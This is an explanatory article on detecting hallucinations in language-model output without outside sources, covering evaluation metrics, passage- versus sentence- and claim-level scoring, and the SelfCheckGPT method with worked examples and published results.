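# Detecting hallucinations in whole passages and in single sentences, and reverse validation without outside sources

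## What is a hallucination, and what does it mean to detect one without outside sources?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each using probabilities it learned from a large body of writing. A hallucination is a statement by such a model that is false or that nobody can verify. Hallucinations usually read as well as the true statements around them, so researchers have built detectors, which are programs that try to find hallucinations in finished text.

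In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a state-of-the-art open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author of their paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Some hallucinations contradict a recorded fact, such as a person's birthday, but others don't contradict anything. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies the second kind as fabrication, which includes claims that no available source could settle, such as a founding date for a village that left no records. Yang, Sun and Wan (2023), in *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection*, count both false and unverifiable statements as hallucinations, which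 they describe as the normal usage in work on language models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, also include true statements that a model reaches by luck, without support in its training data. These are hard to identify from outside the model, and benchmarks generally score them as true.

The distinction between factuality and faithfulness causes more trouble. An answer is factual if it is true of the world, and faithful if the source in the prompt supports it. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) opens with a prompt that contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London". A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. That answer is factual but not faithful, while a summary that copies an error from its source is faithful but false. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov,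 2026), a study of how hallucination benchmarks differ, warns against comparing scores across benchmarks that measure such different things. Here, "hallucination" means a failure of factuality unless a given source text is explicitly the standard.

### Why models write fluent falsehoods

A language model is trained to give high probability to text like the text it has seen. It can learn spelling and grammar because they follow patterns, but no pattern lets it work out a person's birthday. If the birthday appeared once or never in the training data, the model still spreads probability over plausible dates and produces one of them. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this. Under their assumptions, a model that has finished only the first stage of training will err on arbitrary facts at a rate at least close to the share of those facts that appeared exactly once in the training data. If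 20% of birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contained no mistakes.

A model could avoid the bound by answering "I don't know". But most of the popular benchmarks examined give that answer no credit, so developers who tune models for high scores also tune them to guess.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) describes the same thing for a single word. After "Lionel Messi is a", the word "footballer" gets most of the probability. After "John Smith is a", the probability is spread over many professions, and whichever one the model picks is likely to be wrong.

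So hallucinations should be more common on obscure subjects, and they are. In 2023, Yang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 300 short encyclopedia articles for PHD, their benchmark of human-labelled passages. Hallucinations appeared in 14% of the articles on subjects with more than a million Google results, and in 40% of those on subjects with fewer than 100,000. Newer models still have this problem. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) asked models about terms that do not exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry", so that any information in the reply is a hallucination by definition. Across six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, a third of the questions about a term's meaning got an invented answer. Over all questions, the rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Frontier models also failed to abstain, especially when the question was worded as if the term existed.

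The kind of error does change with scale. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), models of 8 to 32 billion parameters failed to recognise the subject of the question in about 55% of cases, and larger proprietary models in about 12%. Yet roughly 40% of the larger models' responses contained a single hallucinated fact, which is hard to detect when the rest of the text is fine.

### Looking it up, or not

Several automated systems check claims by looking them up. One of them, VeriScore, splits an answer into claims (the smallest statements that a reader could check separately), searches Google for each claim, and has a model compare the claim with the results. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that an average answer of 14 sentences yields 23 claims, so VeriScore needs 14 calls to the model that extracts claims, 23 searches and 23 calls to the model that verifies them. That is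 about 60 calls and 100 seconds for one answer. The system introduced in the paper searches with whole sentences, then splits and judges the claims in a single pass. It runs 6.6 times as fast but still needs the search engine.

Retrieval has drawbacks besides the time it takes. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, point out that it tests whether a claim agrees with the retrieved evidence, so a noisy or irrelevant page can lead to rejecting a true claim or accepting a false one. Retrieval is also sometimes impossible, because the system runs offline or no database covers the subject.

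Zero-resource detection uses no external database, search or reference text, only language models and what they have learned. Manakul and colleagues presented SelfCheckGPT as the first zero-resource detector for models whose users can see only the generated text. SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with other answers to the same prompt.

A checker that uses no outside sources has no access to facts its models never learned. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on facts that had changed after its training. Without search, the model answered 24 of 103 questions correctly, and there is little reason to think that more self-questioning would have corrected the other 79. For this reason, Yang and colleagues see zero-resource checking partly as a filter that runs on every passage, with retrieval used only for the passages it flags.

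A "zero-resource" method can use more than one model. One version of SelfCheckGPT, for example, makes its comparisons with DeBERTa, a much smaller model trained to recognise when one text contradicts another. DeBERTa is used only to compare texts, not as a source of facts about the passage's subject.

### How much of the model a detector can see

Detectors also differ in their access to the model that wrote the text. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets and sorted them in what is now the common way:

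- **Black-box** detectors see only text. They might ask the model how confident it is, or sample several answers and look for disagreement.
- **Grey-box** detectors also see token probabilities. Perplexity, for example, measures how improbable the model found its own words.
- **White-box** detectors see internal activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. A typical one is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on those numbers.

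More access raised the best attainable scores in that comparison but did not reliably improve results. Requiring more access also limits the choice of models. White-box methods generally need a model that runs on one's own machines, according to *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026), whereas commercial interfaces now commonly expose token probabilities. ChatGPT did not expose them in 2023, which explains why so much of the early work, including reverse validation, is black-box. The labels vary somewhat, as Belikova and Rykov classify token probabilities as white-box.

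Whether a detector needs access to the model's internals is separate from whether it needs outside sources. VeriScore is black-box because it needs only the text of an answer, but it is far from zero-resource because it runs 23 Google searches per answer. A probe on activations is white-box and looks nothing up.

### What the scores mean

Suppose human annotators have read 100 texts and found hallucinations in 20 of them. The share of texts with a hallucination, here 20%, is the base rate. A detector then goes through the same 100 texts (all the numbers are invented):

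| | Detector flags | Detector passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Factual | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The 4 hallucinated texts that got through are misses. The 8 factual texts that the detector flagged are false alarms. The usual measures are all ratios of these counts:

- **Precision** is the share of flagged texts that really are hallucinated: 16/24, or 0.67.
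- **Recall** is the share of hallucinated texts that the detector flagged: 16/20, or 0.80.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It works out as twice the hits, divided by twice the hits plus misses plus false alarms: 32/44, or 0.73.
- **Accuracy** is the share of all verdicts that are right: 88/100, or 0.88.
- **Balanced accuracy** averages recall with the share of factual texts that the detector passed (72/80, or 0.90), which gives 0.85.

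F1 does not count the 72 factual texts that the detector correctly passed, so the score depends on which class a researcher treats as the target. If factual texts are the target instead, F1 for the same verdicts rises to 0.92.

A detector that flags every text is useless. On 100 texts, 20 of them hallucinated, it catches all 20 and raises 80 false alarms, so its recall is 1.00 and its precision is 0.20, the base rate. Its F1 also depends only on the base rate *b* and equals 2*b*/(1 + *b*), which is 0.33 here. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that when a detector has no information, flagging everything maximises expected F1.

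At a base rate of 20% that does no harm, since 0.33 looks as bad as it should. But turn the dataset around, so that 80 of the 100 texts are hallucinated, and let the real detector keep the same skill (it still catches 80% of hallucinated texts and passes 90% of factual ones):

| Measure | Real detector, 20% hallucinated | Flags everything, 20% | Real detector, 80% hallucinated | Flags everything, 80% |
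|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The useless detector now scores higher on F1 and almost as high on accuracy. Only balanced accuracy is unchanged. This problem can arise in practice. One of the two test sets that Yang and colleagues used consists of 200 passages, all non-factual. They report only accuracy on it, which is equal to recall when every passage is non-factual, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%.

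Many detectors produce a score instead of a yes-or-no answer, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged. Two measures of detector performance avoid this choice by covering all thresholds.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated text scores higher than a randomly chosen factual one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, whatever the base rate of hallucinations. Flagging every text also gives 0.5, because every pair is then a tie.

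AUC-PR is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that random scores give an AUC-PR equal to the base rate. That floor is 0.20 on the first invented dataset and 0.80 on the second.

An AUC-PR is hard to interpret without knowing what random guessing would score. In the SelfCheckGPT experiments, 73% of the sentences were non-factual. GPT-3's own token probabilities found them with an AUC-PR of 83.21 out of 100, only about 10 points above the 72.96 expected from random guessing. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) looks for the exact token where a hallucination begins, and only 2.4% of tokens qualify. Its AUC-PR of 0.362 is therefore 15 times what random guessing would score. The same detector has an AUROC of 0.895, which on its own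 doesn't show how many of the flagged tokens are false alarms.

AUROC can also be misleading on imbalanced data. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) scored random guesses at many base rates. Their AUROC stayed centred on 0.5, but it varied so much between runs that a single run could reach about 0.75 by chance.

Because a passage can be slightly wrong or wrong throughout, some studies score passages by degree instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Manakul and colleagues averaged the human labels for each passage's sentences to get a passage score, then measured how well a detector's scores correlate with these human scores. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation compares only their rankings. Both run from −1 to 1. Neither shows where to set the threshold for flagging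 a passage. For example, a detector whose score was always half the human score would correlate perfectly and still pass many bad passages at a cut-off of 0.5.

All of this assumes that the human labels are correct, but annotators disagree. Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) presents it alongside related measures and gives its formula as (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ), where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If a second annotator replaces the detector in the first table, the two annotators agree on 88 of 100 texts. One marks 20% of texts as hallucinated and the other 24%, so they would agree on about 66% by chance (0.20 × 0.24 plus 0.80 × 0.76). Kappa is then 0.65, well below the observed agreement of 0.88. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or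 more annotators. When kappa is low, a detector's disagreements with the labels may be due to the annotators' errors as much as its own.

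## Why is judging a whole passage different from judging a sentence?

The question "Who wrote *1984*?" has a one-sentence answer, so one score is enough. "Who is George Orwell?" usually gets several sentences, and some can be right while others are wrong. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) uses a similar pair of questions to explain why most methods built for short answers don't transfer directly to long ones. Researchers have to decide how much error makes a long answer bad as a whole, and they have done this in different ways.

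### Turning sentence verdicts into a passage verdict

Suppose a checker gives each sentence a score of 0 if it is true, 0.5 if it is partly false and 1 if it is wholly false. There are three common ways to get from those scores to a verdict on the passage:

- The **strict rule** fails the passage if any sentence contains any error. Yang and colleagues labelled PHD this way, so "even a minor error" makes a passage non-factual.
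- The **average rule** takes the mean of the sentence scores. Manakul and colleagues applied it both to the human labels and to SelfCheckGPT's own scores.
- The **worst-sentence rule** takes the highest sentence score.

If the sentence verdicts are just yes or no, the worst-sentence rule and the strict rule are the same thing. With graded scores, all three can disagree:

| Passage of eight sentences | Strict rule | Average rule | Worst-sentence rule |
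|---|---|---|---|
| One wholly false, seven true | Fails | 0.125 | 1 |
| All eight partly false | Fails | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first passage has one wholly false sentence in eight, so its average score is only 0.125, which would pass at most cut-offs, but it fails the strict rule. The second passage is four times as bad as the first by the average rule, but half as bad by the worst-sentence rule. Both passages fail the strict rule, which does not rank them.

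Judging whole responses instead of single claims can change which model looks better. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported both error rates for several models, measured on real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on. Its older model o3 had a slightly smaller share of wrong claims than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%), but a larger share of responses with at least one major wrong claim (22.0% against 20.6%). The gaps are small, and only the second figure is limited to major errors.

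The best way to combine the scores of a passage's parts depends on how the passage was graded. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) scored long answers from five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Scoring each answer by its least trustworthy part instead of the average of its parts lowered the correlation with the answer's grade by 0.10 to 0.17. But each grade was itself an average, which favours averaging.

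Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, got the opposite result one level down, when combining facts into a sentence score. Their detector splits text into small facts, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure), and checks each one against other answers from the model. They tried scoring each sentence by the average of its facts' scores and by the worst one. The sentence labels followed the strict rule, and using the worst score worked better. On their own dataset, the best version had an AUC-PR of 48.52 with the worst score and 36.16 with the average, compared with 21.70 for random guessing.

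Yang and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on PHD by averaging its sentence scores, although PHD's passage labels are strict. They attribute its poor results to a threshold tuned on text from another model, but the mismatch between averaged scores and strict labels probably hurt too.

The worst-part approach doesn't settle how big a part should be. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) scores an answer by the short stretch of words in which the model had least confidence, and compares this with using the sentence of lowest average confidence. On questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the short stretch did better, with an AUROC of about 78 out of 100, compared with 60 for the sentence. On texts written from structured data, the sentence did better, with 60 compared with 49.

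### What length does to the numbers

Under the strict rule, long passages fail more often simply because they have more sentences. Suppose each sentence independently has a 5% chance of containing an error. The probability that all eight sentences in a passage are correct is 0.95⁸, or about 0.66, so about 34% of such passages contain an error. In general, the share of passages with an error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ for *n* sentences with error rate *p*.

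The same sum applies to the checker's own mistakes. If it raises a false alarm on 5% of true sentences, it will flag 34% of eight-sentence passages that have nothing wrong with them. A false-alarm rate that looks fine for sentences can be hopeless for passages:

| Units checked in a passage | Passages with an error, at 5% per unit | False-alarm rate per unit that keeps the passage rate at 5% |
|---|---|---|
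| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 19% | 1.3% |
| 8 | 34% | 0.64% |
| 14 | 51% | 0.37% |
| 35 | 83% | 0.15% |

The last row is plausible if the units are claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) counted about 35 claims in the average biography written by ChatGPT.

The more false sentences a passage contains, the less likely a checker is to miss them all. Suppose a checker catches 80% of false sentences, wrongly flags 5% of true ones, and flags a passage if it flags any sentence in it. Out of 100 eight-sentence passages with one false sentence each, it will flag about 86, but in 6 of those it will have missed the false sentence and flagged a true one instead. If four of the eight sentences are false, it will flag more than 99% of the passages. This strict rule therefore catches nearly all very bad passages, but it also flags many good ones.

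### Real errors cluster

Errors in real passages are not independent. Annotators judged each sentence of the 238 passages in Manakul and colleagues' WikiBio GPT-3 dataset and rated 27% of the sentences accurate. The average passage has eight sentences. If each sentence's accuracy were independent of the others', an eight-sentence passage would be entirely accurate with probability 0.27⁸, or about 0.00003, and the expected number of such passages in the dataset would be 0.007. *Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports 12. Variation in passage length can't explain the difference, because independence would predict only about one even if every passage had just four sentences.

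Wholly false sentences also tend to cluster in the same passages. About 40% of the sentences are wholly false. If each sentence's accuracy were independent of the others, we would expect less than one passage to consist entirely of such sentences, but Manakul and colleagues' counts imply 32.

Errors also cluster within sentences, including in newer models. Bouchard and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write biographies, with roughly five claims per sentence. About 72% of the claims were correct. If errors were independent, about 20% of sentences would be fully correct, but 46% were. Some of that gap arises because sentences vary in how many claims they contain.

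Errors cluster partly because models make more of them about obscure subjects, so the sentences in a passage on such a subject tend to be wrong together. Min and colleagues found that Wikipedia supported 80% of ChatGPT's claims about the best-known people but 16% of its claims about the most obscure.

Another reason is that errors lead to more errors. If the first sentence gives a chemist the wrong profession, later sentences about that career are unlikely to be right. In biographies by InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, annotators marked 14% of claims as irrelevant, and most of these depended on an earlier unsupported claim. Claims near the end of a biography were also wrong more often than those near the start, although the paper notes that ordinary text mentions basic facts like nationality both earlier and more often, so models learn them better.

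Because errors cluster, the share of sentences that are false does not determine the share of passages that contain an error. When 5% of sentences are false, 34% of eight-sentence passages would contain an error if errors were independent, but only 10% would if errors came in groups of four within a passage. Passages with four errors are also easy to catch. Passages with a single error in otherwise accurate text are harder, and many of the larger models' responses in *KGHaluBench* are of this kind.

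### Going up is easier than going down

Given a verdict on each sentence, anyone can work out a verdict on the passage by whichever rule they like. But Belikova and Rykov note that turning a verdict on a whole response into a verdict on its parts requires an extra step to find the error. If an eight-sentence passage fails the strict rule, 255 combinations of bad sentences could explain it. An average score is hardly better, since 0.125 could mean one wholly false sentence or two partly false ones. A pass under the strict rule is more informative because, if it is correct, it clears all eight sentences.

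Sawczyn and colleagues used the WikiBio passages to test how well scores for facts convert into scores for sentences, and the reverse. When they combined fact scores into sentence scores, they got an AUC-PR of 92.45, about one point below the 93.60 of a version of SelfCheckGPT that scores sentences directly. When they gave each fact the average SelfCheckGPT score of the sentences that contained it, the method scored 86.18 at picking out false facts, about seven points below the 93.41 of the detector that scored facts directly.

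### Claims as a smaller unit

Even a single sentence can be too coarse a unit to judge, because, like a passage, it can mix true and false claims. Min and colleagues found an average of 4.4 claims per ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. Calling such a sentence false labels its true claims false too. Calling it partly false is vague, and Min and colleagues argue that annotators will disagree about what counts as partly false. Manakul and colleagues' annotators did agree less when they had to distinguish partly false sentences from wholly false ones.

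Min and colleagues made claim splitting popular with a measure called FActScore. They had three systems write biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT split each biography into a list of claims, which human annotators corrected, and other annotators checked every claim against Wikipedia. An answer's score is the fraction of its claims that are supported, and a model's score is its average over the questions it doesn't decline to answer. In 2023, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Labelling cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, whose estimates came within 2% of the human scores.

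FActScore isn't zero-resource, since it needs Wikipedia. Zero-resource methods later kept the splitting and compared each claim with other answers from the model instead.

FActScore also has the weakness of the average rule, since one serious falsehood among 35 claims lowers the score by less than 3 percentage points. All claims have equal weight, so a wrong middle name counts as much as an invented criminal conviction. A model can also raise its score by writing less, because the formula doesn't account for completeness.

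The score also depends on which tool splits the passage into claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) compared four automatic splitters on the same roughly 6,500 sentences. VeriScore's splitter extracted 7,475 claims and DnD's extracted 29,036. Much of the difference comes from which sentences count as worth checking, since VeriScore found a claim in 40% of them and DnD in 97%.

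The way a passage is split into claims changes the denominator of any claim-based score. If an answer makes four claims and one is false, it scores 75%. A splitter that adds four trivial truths, such as "Einstein was a person", raises the score to 87.5% even though the answer is the same. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites earlier evidence that trivial claims inflate scores this way.

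### Errors that lie between claims

Splitting a response into claims can also hide an error. Fang and colleagues give the example of a response stating that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for the theory of relativity. A splitter turns this into two true claims, that Einstein proposed the theory of relativity and that he received the Nobel Prize. The error is in the reason given for the prize, which was awarded for his work on the photoelectric effect, and neither claim includes that reason. A checker that marks each claim correctly will therefore pass a false sentence, whichever rule it uses to combine the marks.

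Fang and colleagues estimated that errors of this type make up about 10.5% of the two datasets they examined, PHD and WikiBio GPT-3. They built a detector that represents the claims as a connected graph to keep the links between them.

Another answer is to split more carefully. The procedure in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) first breaks sentences into claims and replaces pronouns with names. It then restores any relation of time, cause or comparison that the split removed, adds missing context, and revises each claim so that someone could check it. Because a small language model, Llama 3 8B, does all of this, the procedure can introduce its own mistakes. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* describes, among other errors, a claim in which the splitter misread what "these technologies" referred to, so a checker would be judging something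 the original answer never stated.

Splitting statements too little also causes errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that when a statement with several parts stayed whole, the checker tended to accept it because the evidence supported some of the parts.

Nobody seems to have shown when a claim can be broken into parts without changing its truth. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion for this in the literature it covers. Adding up true claims also can't reveal when a text misleads despite being true in every part. *SoK* warns that this can happen because readers infer more than a text states.

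### Does scoring claims work better?

On long answers, scoring individual claims mostly works better than scoring sentences. Bouchard and colleagues compared the two on biographies and on answers about science and geography. Their simplest method measures how strongly ten other answers to the same prompt support each claim or sentence. The best claim scorer had a higher AUROC than the best sentence scorer in all ten combinations of model and dataset, by 0.05 to 0.12. On Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the best claim scorer reached 0.80 and the best sentence scorer 0.68.

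A sentence contains about five claims and counts as wrong if any of them is wrong. One wrong claim is harder to spot among four correct ones than on its own, so these numbers are not evidence that claim scoring finds more of the same errors.

On the biographies, averaged claim scores had the highest correlation with the grades of whole answers, at 0.60 to 0.74 depending on the model. More surprisingly, a method that only measured how similar whole answers were to each other, without splitting them, reached 0.54 to 0.67, and it beat the best average of sentence scores for every model. So scoring sentence by sentence may be the worst of the three options for someone who only wants a score for the passage. On the science and geography questions, the correlations were lower and the ranking of methods was less stable.

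Checking claims also takes more computation than checking sentences. An answer in this study had about 25 claims and 5 sentences, so comparing each unit with ten samples takes 250 comparisons for claims and 50 for sentences. Splitting the answer into claims also takes a model call. Methods that turn each unit into a question and ask it several times need even more computation, with about 175 extra model calls for claims and 65 for sentences.

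Smaller units often gave worse results with these question-based methods. The claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" leads to the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", which has several right answers because she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. The model can then give a different correct answer each time. The full sentence lists all five professions, so its question has one complete answer.

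Evidence from systems that look claims up is also mixed. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helps when the system has evidence matched to each part and judges the parts reliably. When the evidence was broad or the judgments were noisy, splitting made no difference or did harm. According to work cited in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, weak checkers also gain more from splitting than strong ones, so the case for splitting may weaken as models improve.

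### When one quick verdict is enough

Yang and colleagues argue that one verdict on the whole passage is often enough for a filter that decides whether to retrieve evidence and write a new answer, and that checking every sentence first is slow and expensive. The faster version of reverse validation used about 300 tokens and 2.7 seconds per passage. A method in which one model cross-examines another used about 6,000 tokens and 29 seconds, and a version of SelfCheckGPT took 122 seconds. These figures compare whole methods, though, and cross-examination or repeated sampling would be slow whether it judged passages or sentences.

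A quick verdict on a whole passage can miss errors. When Yang and colleagues simply asked ChatGPT whether each PHD passage was factual, it judged all 300 factual, including the 78 that contained hallucinations. Reverse validation did better, and it flagged at least one passage in which only 10% of the sentences were false. The cross-examination method flagged no passage in which fewer than 60% were false. The 10% figure shows that a whole-passage method can catch a passage with few false sentences, but not how often it does.

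Using a passage-level verdict to decide when to retrieve makes sense if most passages are sound. In PHD, 74% are, so a perfect filter would avoid about three-quarters of the searches. The filter avoids fewer searches as answers get longer. If an answer has 35 claims, each with an independent 5% chance of error, even a perfect filter would send 83% of such answers to retrieval. Knowing which claims are doubtful would avoid many more searches, because a system that doubted only one claim could start with one search instead of searching for every claim as VeriScore does.

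Regenerating a whole passage is harder to justify than retrieving evidence for it. If one sentence in eight is wrong, regenerating the passage discards seven good ones. Errors also cluster by subject, so a model that failed on an obscure person will probably fail again unless it gets new evidence.

A model corrects a passage better when it is told where the errors are. Sawczyn and colleagues asked GPT-4o to correct the WikiBio passages from memory. With no list of errors, which is close to what a verdict on the whole passage provides, 23% of the resulting sentences were factual. A list of suspect sentences raised this to 25%, and a list of suspect facts raised it to 31%. The paper reports these as relative gains of 10.6% and 35.5%. Even in the best case, 64% of the sentences were still false, because a model can't correct what it doesn't know.

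Deleting doubtful claims requires no new knowledge, so it can work where correction fails. Bouchard and colleagues removed the less trusted half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, and the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. But the reader gets a shorter text that sounds more certain than the original and doesn't show what was removed, so their software also returns the original answer with a confidence score for every claim.

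## How can a model check its own text by repeating itself or being questioned?

A model should give the same date every time it is asked for a birthday it has learned, but it will give several if it is guessing, as DeepSeek-V3 did for Adam Kalai's. A consistency check therefore compares an answer with other answers from the model and treats disagreement as a sign of invention. Other methods question the model about a single answer.

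### SelfCheckGPT step by step

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, is the consistency check that most later work compares itself with. It has four steps:

1. The model writes its main answer at temperature 0. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and at 0 the model sticks to the most probable text.
2. The model answers the same prompt *N* more times at temperature 1, where it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. The experiments used 20 of these samples.
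3. A comparison method checks each sentence of the main answer against every sample and gives the sentence a score, usually between 0 (consistent) and 1 (inconsistent).
4. The average of the sentence scores is the passage score.

The samples don't have to be true. They only show which details the model gives again when it starts afresh.

Manakul and colleagues tried five comparison methods for the third step. The **BERTScore** variant looks in each sample for the sentence most similar to the one under test. BERTScore is a measure of similarity that compares the words of two texts using a language model's internal representation of them. If *B* is the BERTScore, *r*ᵢ is sentence *i* of the main answer and *s*ₙₖ is sentence *k* of sample *n*, the score is

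*S*(*i*) = 1 − (1/*N*) Σₙ maxₖ *B*(*r*ᵢ, *s*ₙₖ)

The **NLI** variant looks for contradictions. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. DeBERTa reads a sample together with the sentence and produces a raw score *e* for "implies" and *c* for "contradicts". The method ignores the third option, turns the two scores into a probability of contradiction, and averages over the samples:

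*P*ₙ = exp(*c*) / (exp(*e*) + exp(*c*)), and *S*(*i*) = (1/*N*) Σₙ *P*ₙ

The **prompt** variant gives a language model one sample and one sentence and asks, "Is the sentence supported by the context above?" The value *x*ₙ is 0 for yes, 1 for no and 0.5 for anything else, and

*S*(*i*) = (1/*N*) Σₙ *x*ₙ

The **question-answering** variant generates multiple-choice questions about the sentence. A separate system answers each question once from the main answer and once from every sample. The score rises with the share of samples that lead to a different answer, and questions that the system can't answer from a sample count for less.

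The **n-gram** variant builds a simple language model by counting words in the samples and the main answer, then scores a sentence by how rare its words are in that text. The best version counts single words and scores each sentence by its rarest one. If a surname appears in the main answer but in none of the 20 samples, the surname is probably made up.

### One sentence, five samples

Suppose a model writes a passage about a chemist called Mary Holt, and we want to check the sentence "Holt was born in Leeds in 1931". Holt and the numbers below are invented.

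| Nearest sentence in the sample | Similarity | Probability of contradiction | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She was born in Leeds in 1931." | 0.97 | 0.02 | Yes (0) |
| "Holt was born in Leeds in 1928." | 0.95 | 0.98 | No (1) |
| "Holt was born in York in 1934." | 0.93 | 0.99 | No (1) |
| "Holt studied chemistry at Durham." | 0.70 | 0.40 | No (1) |
| "Born in Leeds in 1931, Holt became a chemist." | 0.90 | 0.03 | Yes (0) |
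| **Score for the sentence** | **0.11** | **0.48** | **0.60** |

The wrong years barely change the BERTScore variant's score, because two sentences that differ only in a date share almost all their words. They do change the scores of the other two variants, which differ in how they treat the fourth sample. That sample doesn't mention Holt's birth, so it doesn't support the sentence, and the prompt variant counts this as fully as a contradiction. A true detail that the model rarely mentions can therefore look invented. The NLI variant gives such a sample a fairly arbitrary score, because its formula drops the "neither" option that fits best.

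If the passage has seven other sentences and each scores 0.2 under the prompt variant, the passage score is (0.6 + 7 × 0.2)/8, or 0.25.

### Results on GPT-3's passages

Manakul and colleagues tested these methods on the 238 WikiBio passages that GPT-3 wrote. The sentence columns give AUC-PR out of 100, and the last column gives the Pearson correlation with human passage scores, multiplied by 100.

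| Method | Non-factual sentences | Wholly false sentences, without the fully invented passages | Passage correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 73.0 | 29.7 | – |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 38.9 | 57.0 |
| GPT-3's least probable token | 87.5 | 35.9 | 57.8 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 82.0 | 46.0 | 58.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT, question answering | 84.3 | 40.1 | 61.1 |
| SelfCheckGPT, single words | 85.6 | 41.0 | 64.7 |
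| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 92.5 | 45.2 | 74.1 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt | 93.4 | 53.2 | 78.3 |

The NLI and prompt variants were clearly the best at finding non-factual sentences. The other three did worse on that task than looking up the least probable token in each sentence, which needs no samples. So repetition was better only when the comparison method was good, at least for a model whose token probabilities are visible.

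The middle column is a harder test because it leaves out the passages that were invented from start to finish, and a detector has to separate wholly false sentences from true and partly false ones. The prompt variant's score of 53.2 is far above random guessing, but it means that, averaged over thresholds, only about half of the flagged sentences were wholly false. Some of the rest were presumably partly false. The high scores in the first column are partly due to passages in which almost any flag is correct.

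### Fewer samples, an encyclopedia, or another model's probabilities

The prompt variant needs one model call for each sentence-sample pair. With 1,908 sentences and 20 samples, the 38,160 calls cost about $200 with GPT-3 and $20 with ChatGPT at 2023 prices. With ChatGPT as the judge, cutting the samples from 20 to 4 lowered the passage correlation only from 78.3 to 76.5. More samples always helped, but by less and less, and the word-counting variant needed the most samples before its performance levelled off.

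The choice of judge also mattered a little. With 4 samples, GPT-3 judging its own text reached 73.1. GPT-3 and ChatGPT gave the same verdict on about 82% of the pairs. Weaker models, including the first LLaMA, couldn't do the task. But a much newer judge adds little on this dataset. Sawczyn and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with Llama 3.1 70B and got an AUC-PR of 93.6, compared with 93.4 for ChatGPT.

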